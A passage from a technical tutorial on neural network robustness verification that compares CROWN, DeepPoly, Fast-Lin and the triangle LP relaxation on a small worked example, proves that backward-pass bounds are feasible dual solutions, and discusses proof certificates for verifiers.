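The upper pass uses s = 0.875 at both neurons and gives the familiar 8.75. A negative weight brings both lines into one pass. For h = a₁ − a₂, the row (1, −1) takes the lower line at the first neuron and the upper line at the second, so

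h ≥ z₁ − 0.875(z₂ + 0.5) = 1.875x₁ + 0.125x₂ − 0.25 ≥ −2.25

The true minimum of h is −2.

Unlike Fast-Lin, CROWN needs separate passes for the lower and upper bounds, because its D depends on the signs of the coefficients. For f, the two rows of input coefficients are (1, 3) and (0.875, 2.625). As in Fast-Lin, the same procedure computes l and u for each hidden layer in turn, which takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total for m layers of n neurons.

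### The minimum-area slope

Zhang and colleagues choose α to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The sum is linear in α, so its minimum is at an end of the range, at α = 1 if u > |l| and α = 0 if u < |l|. If u = |l|, every α gives the same area.

Singh and colleagues minimise the area of the whole region between the lower and upper lines. This is the previous area plus the triangle's area, −lu/2, which does not depend on α, so minimising the previous area gives the same α. The region has area −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1 and u(u − l)/2 for α = 0. In the small network these areas are 1 and 7, compared with 1.75 for the parallelogram that Fast-Lin's lines enclose and 0.875 for the triangle.

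### Abstract interpretation and DeepPoly's domain

Abstract interpretation analyses a program for all its inputs at once by running it on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. An abstract domain is the set of allowed descriptions. For each kind of instruction, an abstract transformer computes a new description from the old one. The transformer is sound if the new description covers every value the instruction can produce from the values covered by the old one. Intervals are the simplest domain, and DeepZ uses another, zonotopes.

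A ReLU network is a program without loops, consisting of assignments such as z₁ ← x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 and a₁ ← max(0, z₁). DeepPoly describes each variable with four items: one linear lower constraint, one linear upper constraint, and two numbers l and u. The constraints may refer only to earlier variables. After the analysis, three of the variables in the small network have these descriptions:

| Variable | Lower constraint | Upper constraint | Interval |
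|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 | x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| a₁ | z₁ | 0.875z₁ + 0.4375 | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| f | 2a₁ + a₂ | 2a₁ + a₂ | [0.5, 8.75] |

The interval of a₁ begins at −0.5, although a ReLU's output is never negative, because the lower constraint a₁ ≥ z₁ allows −0.5. Singh and colleagues maintain the invariant that the recorded intervals contain every value the linear constraints allow. They therefore record αl as the lower limit of an unstable post-activation, and they warn that recording 0 with this constraint would break the invariant.

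DeepPoly keeps one lower constraint per variable, while the triangle has two, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Singh and colleagues drop one because the number of constraints could otherwise grow exponentially. If an expression contains p unstable post-activations with positive coefficients, each can be replaced by either of its lower bounds, which gives 2ᵖ lower constraints. For f in the small network there are four, with minima 0, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. None of them alone reaches the LP optimum of 1, which requires a slope between 0 and 1.

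### Back-substitution

The linear constraints alone do not give numerical limits. To find l for a variable, DeepPoly starts from its lower constraint and repeatedly replaces the variables in it. If the current expression is v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ stands for any earlier variable, the next one is

v + Σ [max(0, wⱼ)·(lower constraint of xⱼ) + min(wⱼ, 0)·(upper constraint of xⱼ)]

To compute a lower bound, the method replaces each variable with its lower constraint if its coefficient is positive and its upper constraint if its coefficient is negative, so the new expression is never greater than the old one. The process ends at the network's inputs, whose constraints are constants such as −1 and 1, so only a constant remains. Upper bounds use the same formula with the two constraints swapped.

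Each part of this calculation has a counterpart in CROWN. The last column follows the lower bound on f.

| DeepPoly | CROWN | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Attach two linear constraints to each ReLU | Choose the lines αz and s(z − l) | a₁ ≥ z₁, a₁ ≤ 0.875(z₁ + 0.5), and the same for neuron 2 |
| Start from the lower constraint of f | Start from the row Â⁽ᴷ⁾ = cᵀ | 2a₁ + a₂ |
| Take max(0, w) or min(w, 0) times a ReLU's constraint | Apply the sign test, multiply by D⁽ᵏ⁾, add the intercepts | 2z₁ + z₂ |
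| Replace pre-activations by their affine constraints | Multiply by W⁽ᵏ⁾ and add A⁽ᵏ⁾b⁽ᵏ⁾ | x₁ + 3x₂ + 4.5 |
| Replace each input by its lower or upper limit | Compute Â⁽⁰⁾x₀ − ε‖Â⁽⁰⁾‖₁ | 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 |
| Store the result as l | Store the result as l | 0.5 |

When each input ranges over [−1, 1], the last replacement in DeepPoly adds −|w| for each input coefficient w. The norm term in CROWN's formula is the sum of these values.

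### When the two give the same number

In exact arithmetic, on a layered ReLU network, full CROWN and DeepPoly passes return the same bound for the same linear function of the outputs if they use

- the same lines for every unstable neuron,
- the same intermediate bounds l and u, and
- the same input set.

The table is essentially the proof, because under these conditions both methods start each step with the same expression and rewrite it in the same way. If both methods compute l and u by full backward passes, the second condition follows from the other two, by the same layer-by-layer argument as for Fast-Lin and the dual network.

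DeepPoly's element starts from constant bounds on each input and so describes a box, while CROWN accepts any ℓp ball. If x ranges over the disc of radius 1, z₁ and z₂ never fall below 1.5 − √2 = 0.086, so both neurons are stable and CROWN returns the exact minimum, 4.5 − √10 = 1.34. DeepPoly would have to enclose the disc in the square and would still return 0.5. This restriction to boxes is easy to remove. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepPoly's back-substitution and then minimises the resulting linear function over an ℓp ball with CROWN's closed form.

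The published procedures can also differ in the output function they bound. Zhang and colleagues define their certified radius by bounding the two classes' scores separately, and mention the tighter bound on the difference only in a footnote. Singh and colleagues always create a new variable for the difference. In their worked example, the first output lies in [1, 5.5] and the second in [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of −1 on the difference, while back-substitution from the new variable gives 1.

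The equality does not extend to other activation functions. For tanh on [−1, 1], CROWN's lower line passes through the right-hand end of the curve and is tangent to it at a negative point found by binary search. DeepPoly's lower line passes through the left-hand end, and its slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. At z = 0, where tanh is 0, CROWN's line is at about −0.05 and DeepPoly's at about −0.34.

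### The tie u = −l

For ReLUs, the slope rules agree unless u = −l. In that case, Zhang and colleagues set α = 1, while Singh and colleagues set α = 0 in their worked example. Singh and colleagues' formal definition requires only the slope in {0, 1} that gives the smaller area, so it does not determine α when the areas are equal. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) restate DeepPoly on the same example network with α = 1 when u = −l.

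That network has two inputs in [−1, 1] and no biases in its hidden layers:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂,  y₂ = x₁ − x₂

y₃ = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂),  y₄ = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂)

o₁ = ReLU(y₃) + ReLU(y₄) + 1,  o₂ = ReLU(y₄)

The property to prove in DeepPoly's example is o₁ > o₂, which holds because o₁ − o₂ = ReLU(y₃) + 1. Both y₁ and y₂ range over [−2, 2], so both are ties. With α = 0 for both, y₃ ≥ 0, so the next ReLU is stable and the lower bound on o₁ − o₂ is 1. CROWN's tie rule instead sets α = 1. With full backward passes, this gives y₃ ≥ y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, whose minimum is −2. The next ReLU is then unstable with u = 3, so the rule sets α = 1 there too, and the lower bound on o₁ − o₂ falls to −1, which is too weak to prove the property.

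The opposite can also happen, so neither tie rule is better in general. For example, if g = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) with x in [−1, 1], the second ReLU is stable, so only the first has a tie between α = 0 and α = 1. With α = 1, the lower bound is x − (x + 1) = −1, the exact minimum of g. With α = 0, it is −(x + 1), which can be as low as −2.

In the first layer, a tie occurs only when the neuron's pre-activation at the centre of the box is exactly zero. This almost never happens with trained weights and real images, but it always happens in small hand-made examples with zero biases and a box centred at the origin.

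Several descriptions of the relationship between CROWN and DeepPoly are therefore compatible. The slope rules can be called slightly different because they give different slopes at a tie, but the procedure is the same once the lines are fixed, so Salman and colleagues are right to group the methods. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, also list both as methods that give every neuron linear lower and upper bounds. α-CROWN is a later method that optimises the slopes, and Le and colleagues describe DeepPoly as the special case with no optimisation steps and each α set to 0 or 1.

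### Early stops and interval bounds

Implementations often depart from the full backward pass, and these departures can change the result more than the tie rule. Singh and colleagues suggest stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the recorded intervals there to trade precision for speed. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) continue the substitution to the input, but also compute a candidate bound from the recorded intervals at every layer on the way and keep the best candidate.

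Zhong and colleagues use the same rule, and in the example it corrects the loose bound produced by α = 1. At the first ReLU layer, y₃ is a sum of two post-activations that they record as lying in [0, 2], so the candidate there is y₃ ≥ 0, which is better than the −2 found at the input. Whether stopping early can help depends on which bounds the implementation records. Singh and colleagues' invariant requires [−2, 2] for these post-activations when α = 1, which would make the candidate −4. Recording a lower bound of 0 breaks their invariant, but the bound is still correct because a ReLU's output cannot be negative.

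Intersecting the backward-pass bounds with bounds from interval arithmetic has the same effect on y₃. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] and CROWN's pass with α = 1 gives [−2, 3], so their intersection is [0, 3]. The neuron becomes stable, but this does not yet prove the property, because a full pass for o₁ − o₂ replaces ReLU(y₃) by y₃ and continues to 2x₁ + 1, whose minimum is still −1. The verifier also has to compare this with the lower bound of 1 from stopping at y₃ ≥ 0, and keep the better of the two. In the small network of the earlier sections, interval arithmetic changes nothing, because its range for f, [0, 10.5], contains [0.5, 8.75].

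Zhong and colleagues also save time by storing a summary for each block of layers, which expresses the block's outputs directly in terms of its inputs. They needed a faster method because DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyse one image on an 18-layer residual network in their CPU setup. The summaries can loosen the bounds, because they fix the lines before the coefficients of a shared neuron have been added together. In the example, ReLU(y₂) contributes to o₁ through y₃ with coefficient 1 and through y₄ with coefficient −0.5. The layer-by-layer pass adds these to get 0.5 before it chooses a line, and its upper bound on o₁ is 5.5. The summary has already used the upper line in y₃ and the lower line in y₄, which raises the bound to 6.

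### Floating-point rounding

Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for real numbers. Singh and colleagues first prove their transformers sound for real numbers, then modify them for floating-point arithmetic, where rounding could push a computed lower bound above the true minimum. In the modified version, each coefficient is an interval whose ends are rounded outwards. If zero lies in the interior of that interval, the coefficient's sign is undetermined, so the analysis replaces the variable with its recorded interval and stops substituting for it. The result can be slightly looser than the exact CROWN bound, but it remains valid for the rounded computation. Müller and colleagues use interval arithmetic for all their GPU computations for the same reason, so they cannot use standard matrix libraries.

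The rounding has no effect on the small network's bounds, because numbers such as 0.875 and 0.4375 have exact binary representations.

### When the smaller area gives the worse bound

Like the criteria behind Fast-Lin's slope, the minimum-area rule ignores the objective, so it need not improve the final bound. Change both biases in the small network from 1.5 to 0.5 and take f = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). Both neurons now have l = −1.5 and u = 2.5. For a common slope α,

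f ≥ α(z₁ + z₂) = α(2x₂ + 1) ≥ −α

| Lower line | Slope α | Area between the lines | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN and DeepPoly | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.625 | 3.75 | −0.625 |
| Flat line | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The ranking by area is the reverse of the ranking by bound. The flat line gives the true minimum, f = 0 at x = (0, −1), where both pre-activations are −0.5. A line αz is 0.5α below the ReLU at that point. The area criterion also counts the error at positive z, where the flat line is poor, but that part of the interval does not affect the minimum of this objective. With biases of 1.5 and the original f, the area rule does better than parallel lines.

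For methods that share the same intermediate bounds, Li and colleagues rank zonotopes as the loosest, polyhedral and dual methods as equally tight, and the LP as the tightest. The counterexample shows that a zonotope method can be tighter than a polyhedral one if each method keeps its published slope rule. All the methods start from the same exact l and u, but DeepZ, a zonotope method, gives −0.625, which equals Fast-Lin's bound and is tighter than CROWN's −1. The ranking does hold if a polyhedral method may choose its slopes freely, because it can then use the same parallel lines as DeepZ. The equality between polyhedral and dual methods also requires equal slopes, since Wong and Kolter's rule α = s gives −0.625 and CROWN's rule gives −1.

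In the published experiments, the minimum-area rule was better on average. Zhang and colleagues compared the average certified radius on 100 test images with random target labels. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN raised the ℓ∞ radius from Fast-Lin's 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer network of the same width for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. Across the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the gains were 19% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues wrote that CROWN took less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but their timings for these two networks range from 1.7 to 2.3 times Fast-Lin's. Singh and colleagues found that DeepPoly verified more images than Fast-Lin and DeepZ on an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, and ran faster than both.

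## 2019: The proof that these bounds are feasible dual solutions

So far, Fast-Lin has matched the dual network at α = s, and DeepPoly has matched CROWN when both use the same lines. In 2019, Salman and colleagues put all these methods into one framework, in which each method relaxes the activation functions and then bounds the optimum of the resulting convex program. The methods differ only in which relaxation they use and how closely they bound its optimum. For ReLU networks, this framework gives a short proof that every backward-pass bound is the objective value of a feasible solution to the dual of the triangle LP.

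### The layer-wise framework

Salman and colleagues start from the exact problem, in which every neuron satisfies a = σ(z) and l ≤ z ≤ u, where σ is the activation function. They relax the equation to the inequalities g₁(z) ≤ a ≤ g₂(z), where g₁ is convex, g₂ is concave and σ lies between them on [l, u]. The relaxed feasible set is convex and contains every run of the network, so the relaxed minimum is at most the exact minimum. They call the relaxation layer-wise because it treats each nonlinear layer separately.

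For an unstable ReLU, three choices of g₁ and g₂ cover most of the methods described so far. The last column gives the range that each choice proves for f in the small network.

| Lower function | Upper function | Method | Range of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u | Interval arithmetic | [0, 10.5] |
| αz | s(z − l) | Backward pass (here with α = 1) | [0.5, 8.75] |
| max(0, z) | s(z − l) | Triangle LP | [1, 8.75] |

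If the region between the two functions shrinks at every neuron, the minimum stays the same or rises. The best choice is therefore the greatest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it, which for the ReLU gives the triangle. In 2017 Ehlers also proposed a relaxation for max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, but it is not optimal in this sense. No method in the framework can give a bound higher than the optimum of the best relaxation, and this limit is the "barrier" in the title of Salman and colleagues' paper.

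### A Lagrangian with one line on each side

The proof concerns the middle row of the table. Each affine layer has a vector μ⁽ᵏ⁾, each lower line has a multiplier p ≥ 0, and each upper line has a multiplier q ≥ 0. The μ of Salman and colleagues is the vector that Wong and Kolter call ν, not the μ that went with the constraint a ≥ 0 in the derivation of the dual network. Salman and colleagues write p and q as λ with a bar below and above, respectively.

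To treat all neurons alike, write the upper line as a ≤ sz + t. An unstable neuron has t = −sl. An active neuron has α = s = 1 and t = 0, and an inactive one has α = s = 0 and t = 0, so that in both cases the two lines coincide and the two inequalities amount to an equation. The Lagrangian is

L = c·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + d + Σₖ μ⁽ᵏ⁾·(z⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾) + Σ [−p(a − αz) + q(a − sz − t)],

where the last sum runs over all hidden neurons. As in Wong and Kolter's derivation, the minimum of L over x in the box and over all real z and a is a lower bound on the program's optimum, and it is −∞ unless the coefficient of every z and every a is zero:

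- for a in the last hidden layer, c + q − p = 0
- for a in an earlier layer k, q − p − W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵀμ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = 0
- for z, μ + αp − sq = 0

The first two conditions involve only the difference q − p, which Salman and colleagues call λ. They also prove that a dual gains nothing from using both lines at the same neuron, provided that it keeps z inside [l, u] when it minimises. So let q = λ and p = 0 where λ is positive, and let p = −λ and q = 0 elsewhere. The conditions then determine everything from the output backwards:

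λ⁽ᴷ⁾ = −c

μ = sλ where λ > 0, and μ = αλ where λ ≤ 0

λ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀμ⁽ᵏ⁾, down to λ⁽⁰⁾

What is left of L is a constant minus λ⁽⁰⁾·x, and its minimum over the box with centre x₀ and radius ε is

g = d − Σₖ μ⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ − Σ t·max(λ, 0) − x₀·λ⁽⁰⁾ − ε‖λ⁽⁰⁾‖₁.

This shows that g is a dual bound for the program with one line on each side. The triangle LP has the same upper line but two lower edges in place of the line αz, so we split each p into αp on the constraint a ≥ z and (1 − α)p on the constraint a ≥ 0. The Lagrangian does not change because α(a − z) + (1 − α)a = a − αz, and neither part is negative because α lies between 0 and 1. So for any slopes between 0 and 1, the recursion gives a dual feasible solution of the triangle LP with value g.

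CROWN also permits a steeper upper line through (l, 0), and the argument still holds. Such a line, s′(z − l) with s′ > s, is the ordinary upper line plus (s′ − s)(z − l), and the triangle implies z ≥ l. The multipliers therefore stay feasible, although the bound gets worse.

### The backward pass computes the same number

We still need to show that CROWN and DeepPoly return g. We claim that the coefficients in the backward pass are the multipliers with their signs reversed, that is, Â⁽ᵏ⁾ = −λ⁽ᵏ⁾ and A⁽ᵏ⁾ = −μ⁽ᵏ⁾, with λ⁽ᵏ⁾ and μ⁽ᵏ⁾ written as row vectors.

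At the last hidden layer, Â⁽ᴷ⁾ = cᵀ and λ⁽ᴷ⁾ = −c, so Â⁽ᴷ⁾ = −λ⁽ᴷ⁾ᵀ. Suppose Â⁽ᵏ⁾ = −λ⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ. The backward pass multiplies each coefficient in Â⁽ᵏ⁾ by α if it is nonnegative and by s if it is negative. The dual recursion multiplies the matching entry of λ⁽ᵏ⁾ by the same factor, because it uses α when the entry is at most zero and s when it is positive. So A⁽ᵏ⁾ = −μ⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ. Then Â⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾ = −(W⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀμ⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ = −λ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᵀ, so the same relation holds at layer k−1.

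The constants also agree. The backward pass adds −A·l = μl = sλl = −tλ for each negative coefficient at an unstable neuron, and A⁽ᵏ⁾b⁽ᵏ⁾ = −μ⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ for each layer. Its final step, Â⁽⁰⁾x₀ − ε‖Â⁽⁰⁾‖₁, equals −x₀·λ⁽⁰⁾ − ε‖λ⁽⁰⁾‖₁. These terms sum to g, which completes the proof.

The table below translates between the three notations. Its last column shows the example h = a₁ − a₂ from the discussion of CROWN (α = 1).

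| Coefficients of | Salman and colleagues | Wong and Kolter | CROWN | Example h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-activations a | −λ⁽¹⁾ | −ν̂⁽¹⁾ | Â⁽¹⁾ | (1, −1) |
| Pre-activations z | −μ⁽¹⁾ | −ν⁽¹⁾ | A⁽¹⁾ | (1, −0.875) |
| Inputs x | −λ⁽⁰⁾ | −ν̂⁽⁰⁾ | Â⁽⁰⁾ | (1.875, 0.125) |

Liu and colleagues state in their survey that the nodes of the dual network are Lagrange multipliers only if the bounds l ≤ z ≤ u are not separate constraints in the problem. The derivation above meets this condition because the triangle relaxation implies those bounds at unstable neurons and the LP omits them at stable ones.

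### Checking the signs

The formula for g differs in one sign from the one in Salman and colleagues' paper. Their main text and the end of the appendix that derives the recursion give the intercept of the upper line a plus sign, as +Σ t·max(λ, 0). The conference version has the same error. A proposition earlier in the appendix has the correct minus sign, and the proofs of their theorems do not use the faulty formula.

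The small network shows which is right. For the lower bound on f with α = 1, λ⁽¹⁾ = μ⁽¹⁾ = (−2, −1). The multipliers are thus 2 on a₁ ≥ z₁ and 1 on a₂ ≥ z₂. Then λ⁽⁰⁾ = (−1, −3) and

g = 1.5 × 3 − (1 + 3) = 0.5,

as before. This does not test the doubtful sign, since no upper line takes part. The function h does test it. There λ⁽¹⁾ = (−1, 1), μ⁽¹⁾ = (−1, 0.875) and t = 0.4375, so

g = 0.1875 − 0.4375 − 2 = −2.25.

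With a plus sign, the result would be −1.375, which is not a lower bound because h equals −2 at x = (−1, 1). An implementation that used the printed formula could certify networks that have counterexamples.

### Which slopes give which method

Salman and colleagues call the recursion greedy, because it picks each μ to maximise the contribution of its own neuron and ignores the effect on earlier layers. Where λ is positive, this leaves only μ = sλ. Where λ is negative, the contribution of the neuron within the triangle relaxation is zero for every μ between λ and 0, so the greedy rule accepts any slope α from 0 to 1. The published methods break this tie in different ways. For the lower bound on f, they distribute the output weights 2 and 1 over the lower edges of the two triangles like this:

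| Slopes (α₁, α₂) | a₁ ≥ z₁ | a₁ ≥ 0 | a₂ ≥ z₂ | a₂ ≥ 0 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.875, 0.875): Wong and Kolter's default, Fast-Lin, DeepZ | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |
| (1, 1): CROWN, DeepPoly | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0): flat lower lines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1): an optimal choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In general, Wong and Kolter's theorem covers the whole family: α = s gives Fast-Lin, and the minimum-area rule gives CROWN and DeepPoly.

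### Fixed-slope bound, LP optimum, true minimum

By weak duality, a dual feasible solution never has a value above the LP optimum, and the LP optimum never exceeds the true minimum. Therefore

fixed-slope bound ≤ triangle LP optimum ≤ true minimum.

Both inequalities can be strict. For h, CROWN's bound is −2.25, the LP minimum is −2.1875 and the true minimum is −2. The LP minimum occurs at x = (−1, −0.5), a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.875 × 2.5. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.875 happens to give the LP minimum exactly.

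The first inequality compares the bound with the fixed-bounds LP, which uses the same l and u. It extends to the recursive LP by induction on the layers. Both methods compute exact intervals in the first layer. If the backward pass's intervals contain the recursive LP's up to some layer, then its triangles contain the recursive LP's feasible points, and the LP built on them has a minimum no higher than the recursive LP's. The backward pass's lower bound is at most that minimum, so its interval in the next layer contains the recursive LP's interval. At the output, the order from lowest to highest is the fixed-slope bound, the fixed-bounds LP with the same intervals, the recursive LP and the true minimum.

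Tighter intermediate bounds never loosen the LP bound, but they can loosen CROWN's. Consider the variant of the small network with both biases equal to 0.5 and f = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). With the exact interval [−1.5, 2.5], CROWN sets α = 1 and gets a bound of −1. With the looser but still valid interval [−3, 2.5], it sets α = 0 and gets 0, the true minimum. The order above holds in both cases.

The proof limits how tight a bound the backward pass can give, but it does not show when the pass reaches that limit. That question has to be answered separately for the program with one line on each side of the ReLU and for the triangle LP.

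### Strong duality and Slater's condition

In Theorem 4.1, Salman and colleagues state that the relaxed program and its dual have the same optimal value if the bounding functions have finite slope between l and u. The theorem adds nothing for ReLU networks on a box, because both problems are then linear programs. It matters for activations such as tanh, whose best relaxation has curved edges.

Convex programs do not always have strong duality. Slater's condition, the standard sufficient condition, requires a feasible point that satisfies every nonlinear inequality strictly. Salman and colleagues give two small networks in which no such point exists. The first has weight 0 and bias −1, with the valid but loose interval [−1, 1]. Its only possible z is −1, where the lower function and the upper line both equal 0, so a must be 0. The second has z₁ = x with x in [−1, 1], followed by z₂ = a₁ −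 1 with the prescribed interval [0, 1], which forces a₁ = 1, a corner of the triangle. Cases like the second can arise when a verifier splits a neuron into active and inactive cases and prescribes the sign of z in each.

Their proof instead rests on how fast the optimum falls when the constraints are loosened slightly. In the small network, loosening a₁ ≥ z₁ to a₁ ≥ z₁ − 0.1 lowers the LP minimum from 1 to 0.9. This rate of 1 is the constraint's optimal multiplier. If the rate is not finite, no optimal multiplier exists. For example, the minimum of v subject to v² ≤ 0 is 0, but under v² ≤ δ it is −√δ, and the rate of fall grows without limit as δ goes to 0. The minimum of v + yv² over all v is −1/(4y), so no multiplier y gives the optimum of 0.

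Salman and colleagues show that a network cannot behave like this. If each constraint may be off by a small amount, the reachable activations in each layer move by at most a fixed multiple of the total error, because the weight matrices and bounding functions can stretch an error only by a bounded factor. So the optimum falls by at most C times the total error, for some finite C. The optimum is also a convex function of the errors, and a convex function that falls at a finite rate from the origin has a non-vertical supporting plane there. The slopes of that plane are multipliers that attain the optimum.

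### The Lagrangian of the nonconvex problem

One might hope to pass the barrier by never relaxing the ReLU in the first place. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, attached multipliers directly to the equations a = max(0, z) of the exact problem. They wrote it as the maximisation of a violation. In the form used here, the bound is the minimum of

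c·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + d + Σₖ μ⁽ᵏ⁾·(z⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾) + Σ λ(a − max(0, z))

over x in the box and over z and a within their known intervals. The λ here can have either sign. Any μ and λ give a valid bound, because all the added terms are zero on a real run of the network.

The best bound of this kind nevertheless equals the triangle LP optimum, because the expression splits into a separate minimisation for each neuron. With the coefficient of a at zero, each unstable neuron contributes the minimum of μz − λ·max(0, z) over [l, u]. This is the minimum of the linear function μz − λa over the graph of the ReLU on that interval. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, which here is the triangle. Both minima equal the smallest of μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u, the values at the triangle's three corners. The two duals therefore give the same value for every choice of multipliers,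 and so have the same optimum.

Dvijotham and colleagues proved the ReLU case, and Theorem 4.2 of Salman and colleagues extends it to any nonlinear layer whose outputs each depend on a separate set of inputs. The theorem's proof uses the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, which in effect states that adding any linear function to a function or to its best convex lower bound gives the same minimum. Corollary 4.3 combines this with strong duality to show that the best layer-wise relaxation and the Lagrangian dual of the nonconvex problem give the same bound for ReLU, step, ELU, sigmoid, tanh and polynomial activations, and for max pooling over disjoint windows.

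*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) compares this dual with the propagation methods. The convex hull of the ReLU's graph lies between any single pair of bounding lines, so the optimum of the dual is at least as high as any bound from a single pair.

The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation, but its bound is valid for any choice of multipliers. In the small network, μ = (−1, −1) and λ = (−2, −1) give the LP optimum of 1. Changing μ to (−3, −1) with the same λ corresponds to a slope of α = 1.5 at the first neuron. The backward pass would be invalid with that slope, because the line 1.5z lies above the ReLU for positive z. In the dual, the first neuron contributes the corner value (−3 + 2) × 3.5 = −3.5, and the total bound is −3.5, which is loose but valid. An optimiser can therefore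 change the multipliers freely and stop at any time. The dual objective, which is maximised, is also concave in μ and λ. Wong and Kolter's J, as a function of the slopes, is not concave in general for deeper networks, because it contains products of slopes from different layers.

Dvijotham and colleagues also allow non-convex input sets, provided that linear functions are easy to optimise over them. One such set contains the images in which at most k pixels change, each by at most ε. A linear function reaches its minimum over this set when the k pixels with the largest coefficients in absolute value each change by ε. If only one of the two inputs of the small network may move away from 0, the backward pass ends with x₁ + 3x₂ + 4.5 ≥ 1.5 instead of 0.5, and 1.5 is the exact minimum, reached at x = (0, −1).

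### Multipliers as certificates

Since any dual feasible solution proves a bound, the multipliers can serve as a certificate. Anyone can check it by confirming that the multipliers have the right signs, that the coefficients cancel and that the constant matches the reported bound, without rerunning the verifier or trusting its code. One multiplier vector with a favourable dual value is enough to verify the property, however it was found, so *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) uses a second neural network to produce the multipliers.

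In the small network, the sum that gave the LP minimum certifies f ≥ 1. It adds a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁ and a₂ ≥ z₂ once each and x₂ ≥ −1 twice. It needs no intermediate bounds, because ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z for all real z. The certificate for f ≤ 8.75 uses the upper lines, which are valid only on [−0.5, 3.5], so it must also include a proof that the ReLU inputs lie in that interval. In a deep network, the intervals for the later layers are themselves dual bounds, so a full certificate contains one set of multipliers for the output and further sets for the hidden neurons whose upper lines or fixed states it uses.

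Storing the slopes α is enough, because a checker can recompute λ and μ from them by the recursion. Any slopes between 0 and 1 yield a correct bound. Multipliers from a numerical LP solver are less convenient, because they usually satisfy the equations only up to a small tolerance.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) avoids tolerances by using rational numbers. For constraints of the form Av ≤ b, the checker checks that the multipliers y are nonnegative and computes yᵀA and yᵀb once. Its running time is linear in the number of nonzero entries of A and in the length of the rationals.

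Complete verifiers use Farkas certificates, which are closely related to dual solutions and prove that a set of linear constraints has no solution. A certificate consists of nonnegative multipliers for the constraints, chosen so that the weighted constraints add up to a contradiction. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a worked example. Two hidden quantities satisfy v₁ ≤ 1/4 and v₂ ≤ 1/4, and a counterexample with a margin of at least 1/12 would need v₁ + v₂ ≥ 7/12. With multipliers (1, 1, 1), the constraints add up to 0 ≤ −1/12. Every positive dual bound can be converted into such a certificate. For example, if the multipliers prove f ≥ 1, adding the constraint f ≤ 0 with multiplier 1 gives 1 ≤ 0.

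A complete verifier splits the problem into cases, so its proof is a tree with one Farkas vector at each leaf. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes these trees and the lemmas that a verifier learns when it uses a nonlinear activation to tighten a bound. Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise-linear networks, produces proofs of this kind. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that researchers check the proofs instead of the verifier because a mature verifier is a complex multi-platform library that would be nearly infeasible to verify directly. The proof checker must still be correct. Marabou has its own checker, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that researchers have also checked Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a separate language.

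*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings CROWN-style certificates into Lean 4, a programming language and theorem prover with a small trusted core. External verifiers may propose a certificate, and Lean checks it against a formal definition of the network. This addresses errors that dual feasibility alone cannot catch. For example, an exporter can change a network's padding convention on the way to the verifier, so that the certificate is correct for the wrong network. *TorchLean* uses the same definition to run and check the network, with explicit models of 32-bit arithmetic, but the proofs do not cover the GPU routines.

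### Proving the method once

The alternative to checking every certificate is to prove that the analysis is sound for all networks. Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues, including Gagandeep Singh of DeepPoly, designed a small language for this purpose in *ConstraintFlow* (2024). DeepPoly takes 13 lines in it, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation. The paper describes back-substitution as computing "an approximate solution to a linear program" whose constraints are the DeepPoly constraints of all previous layers. The duality proof supports this description and also shows that the approximation always gives a valid bound.

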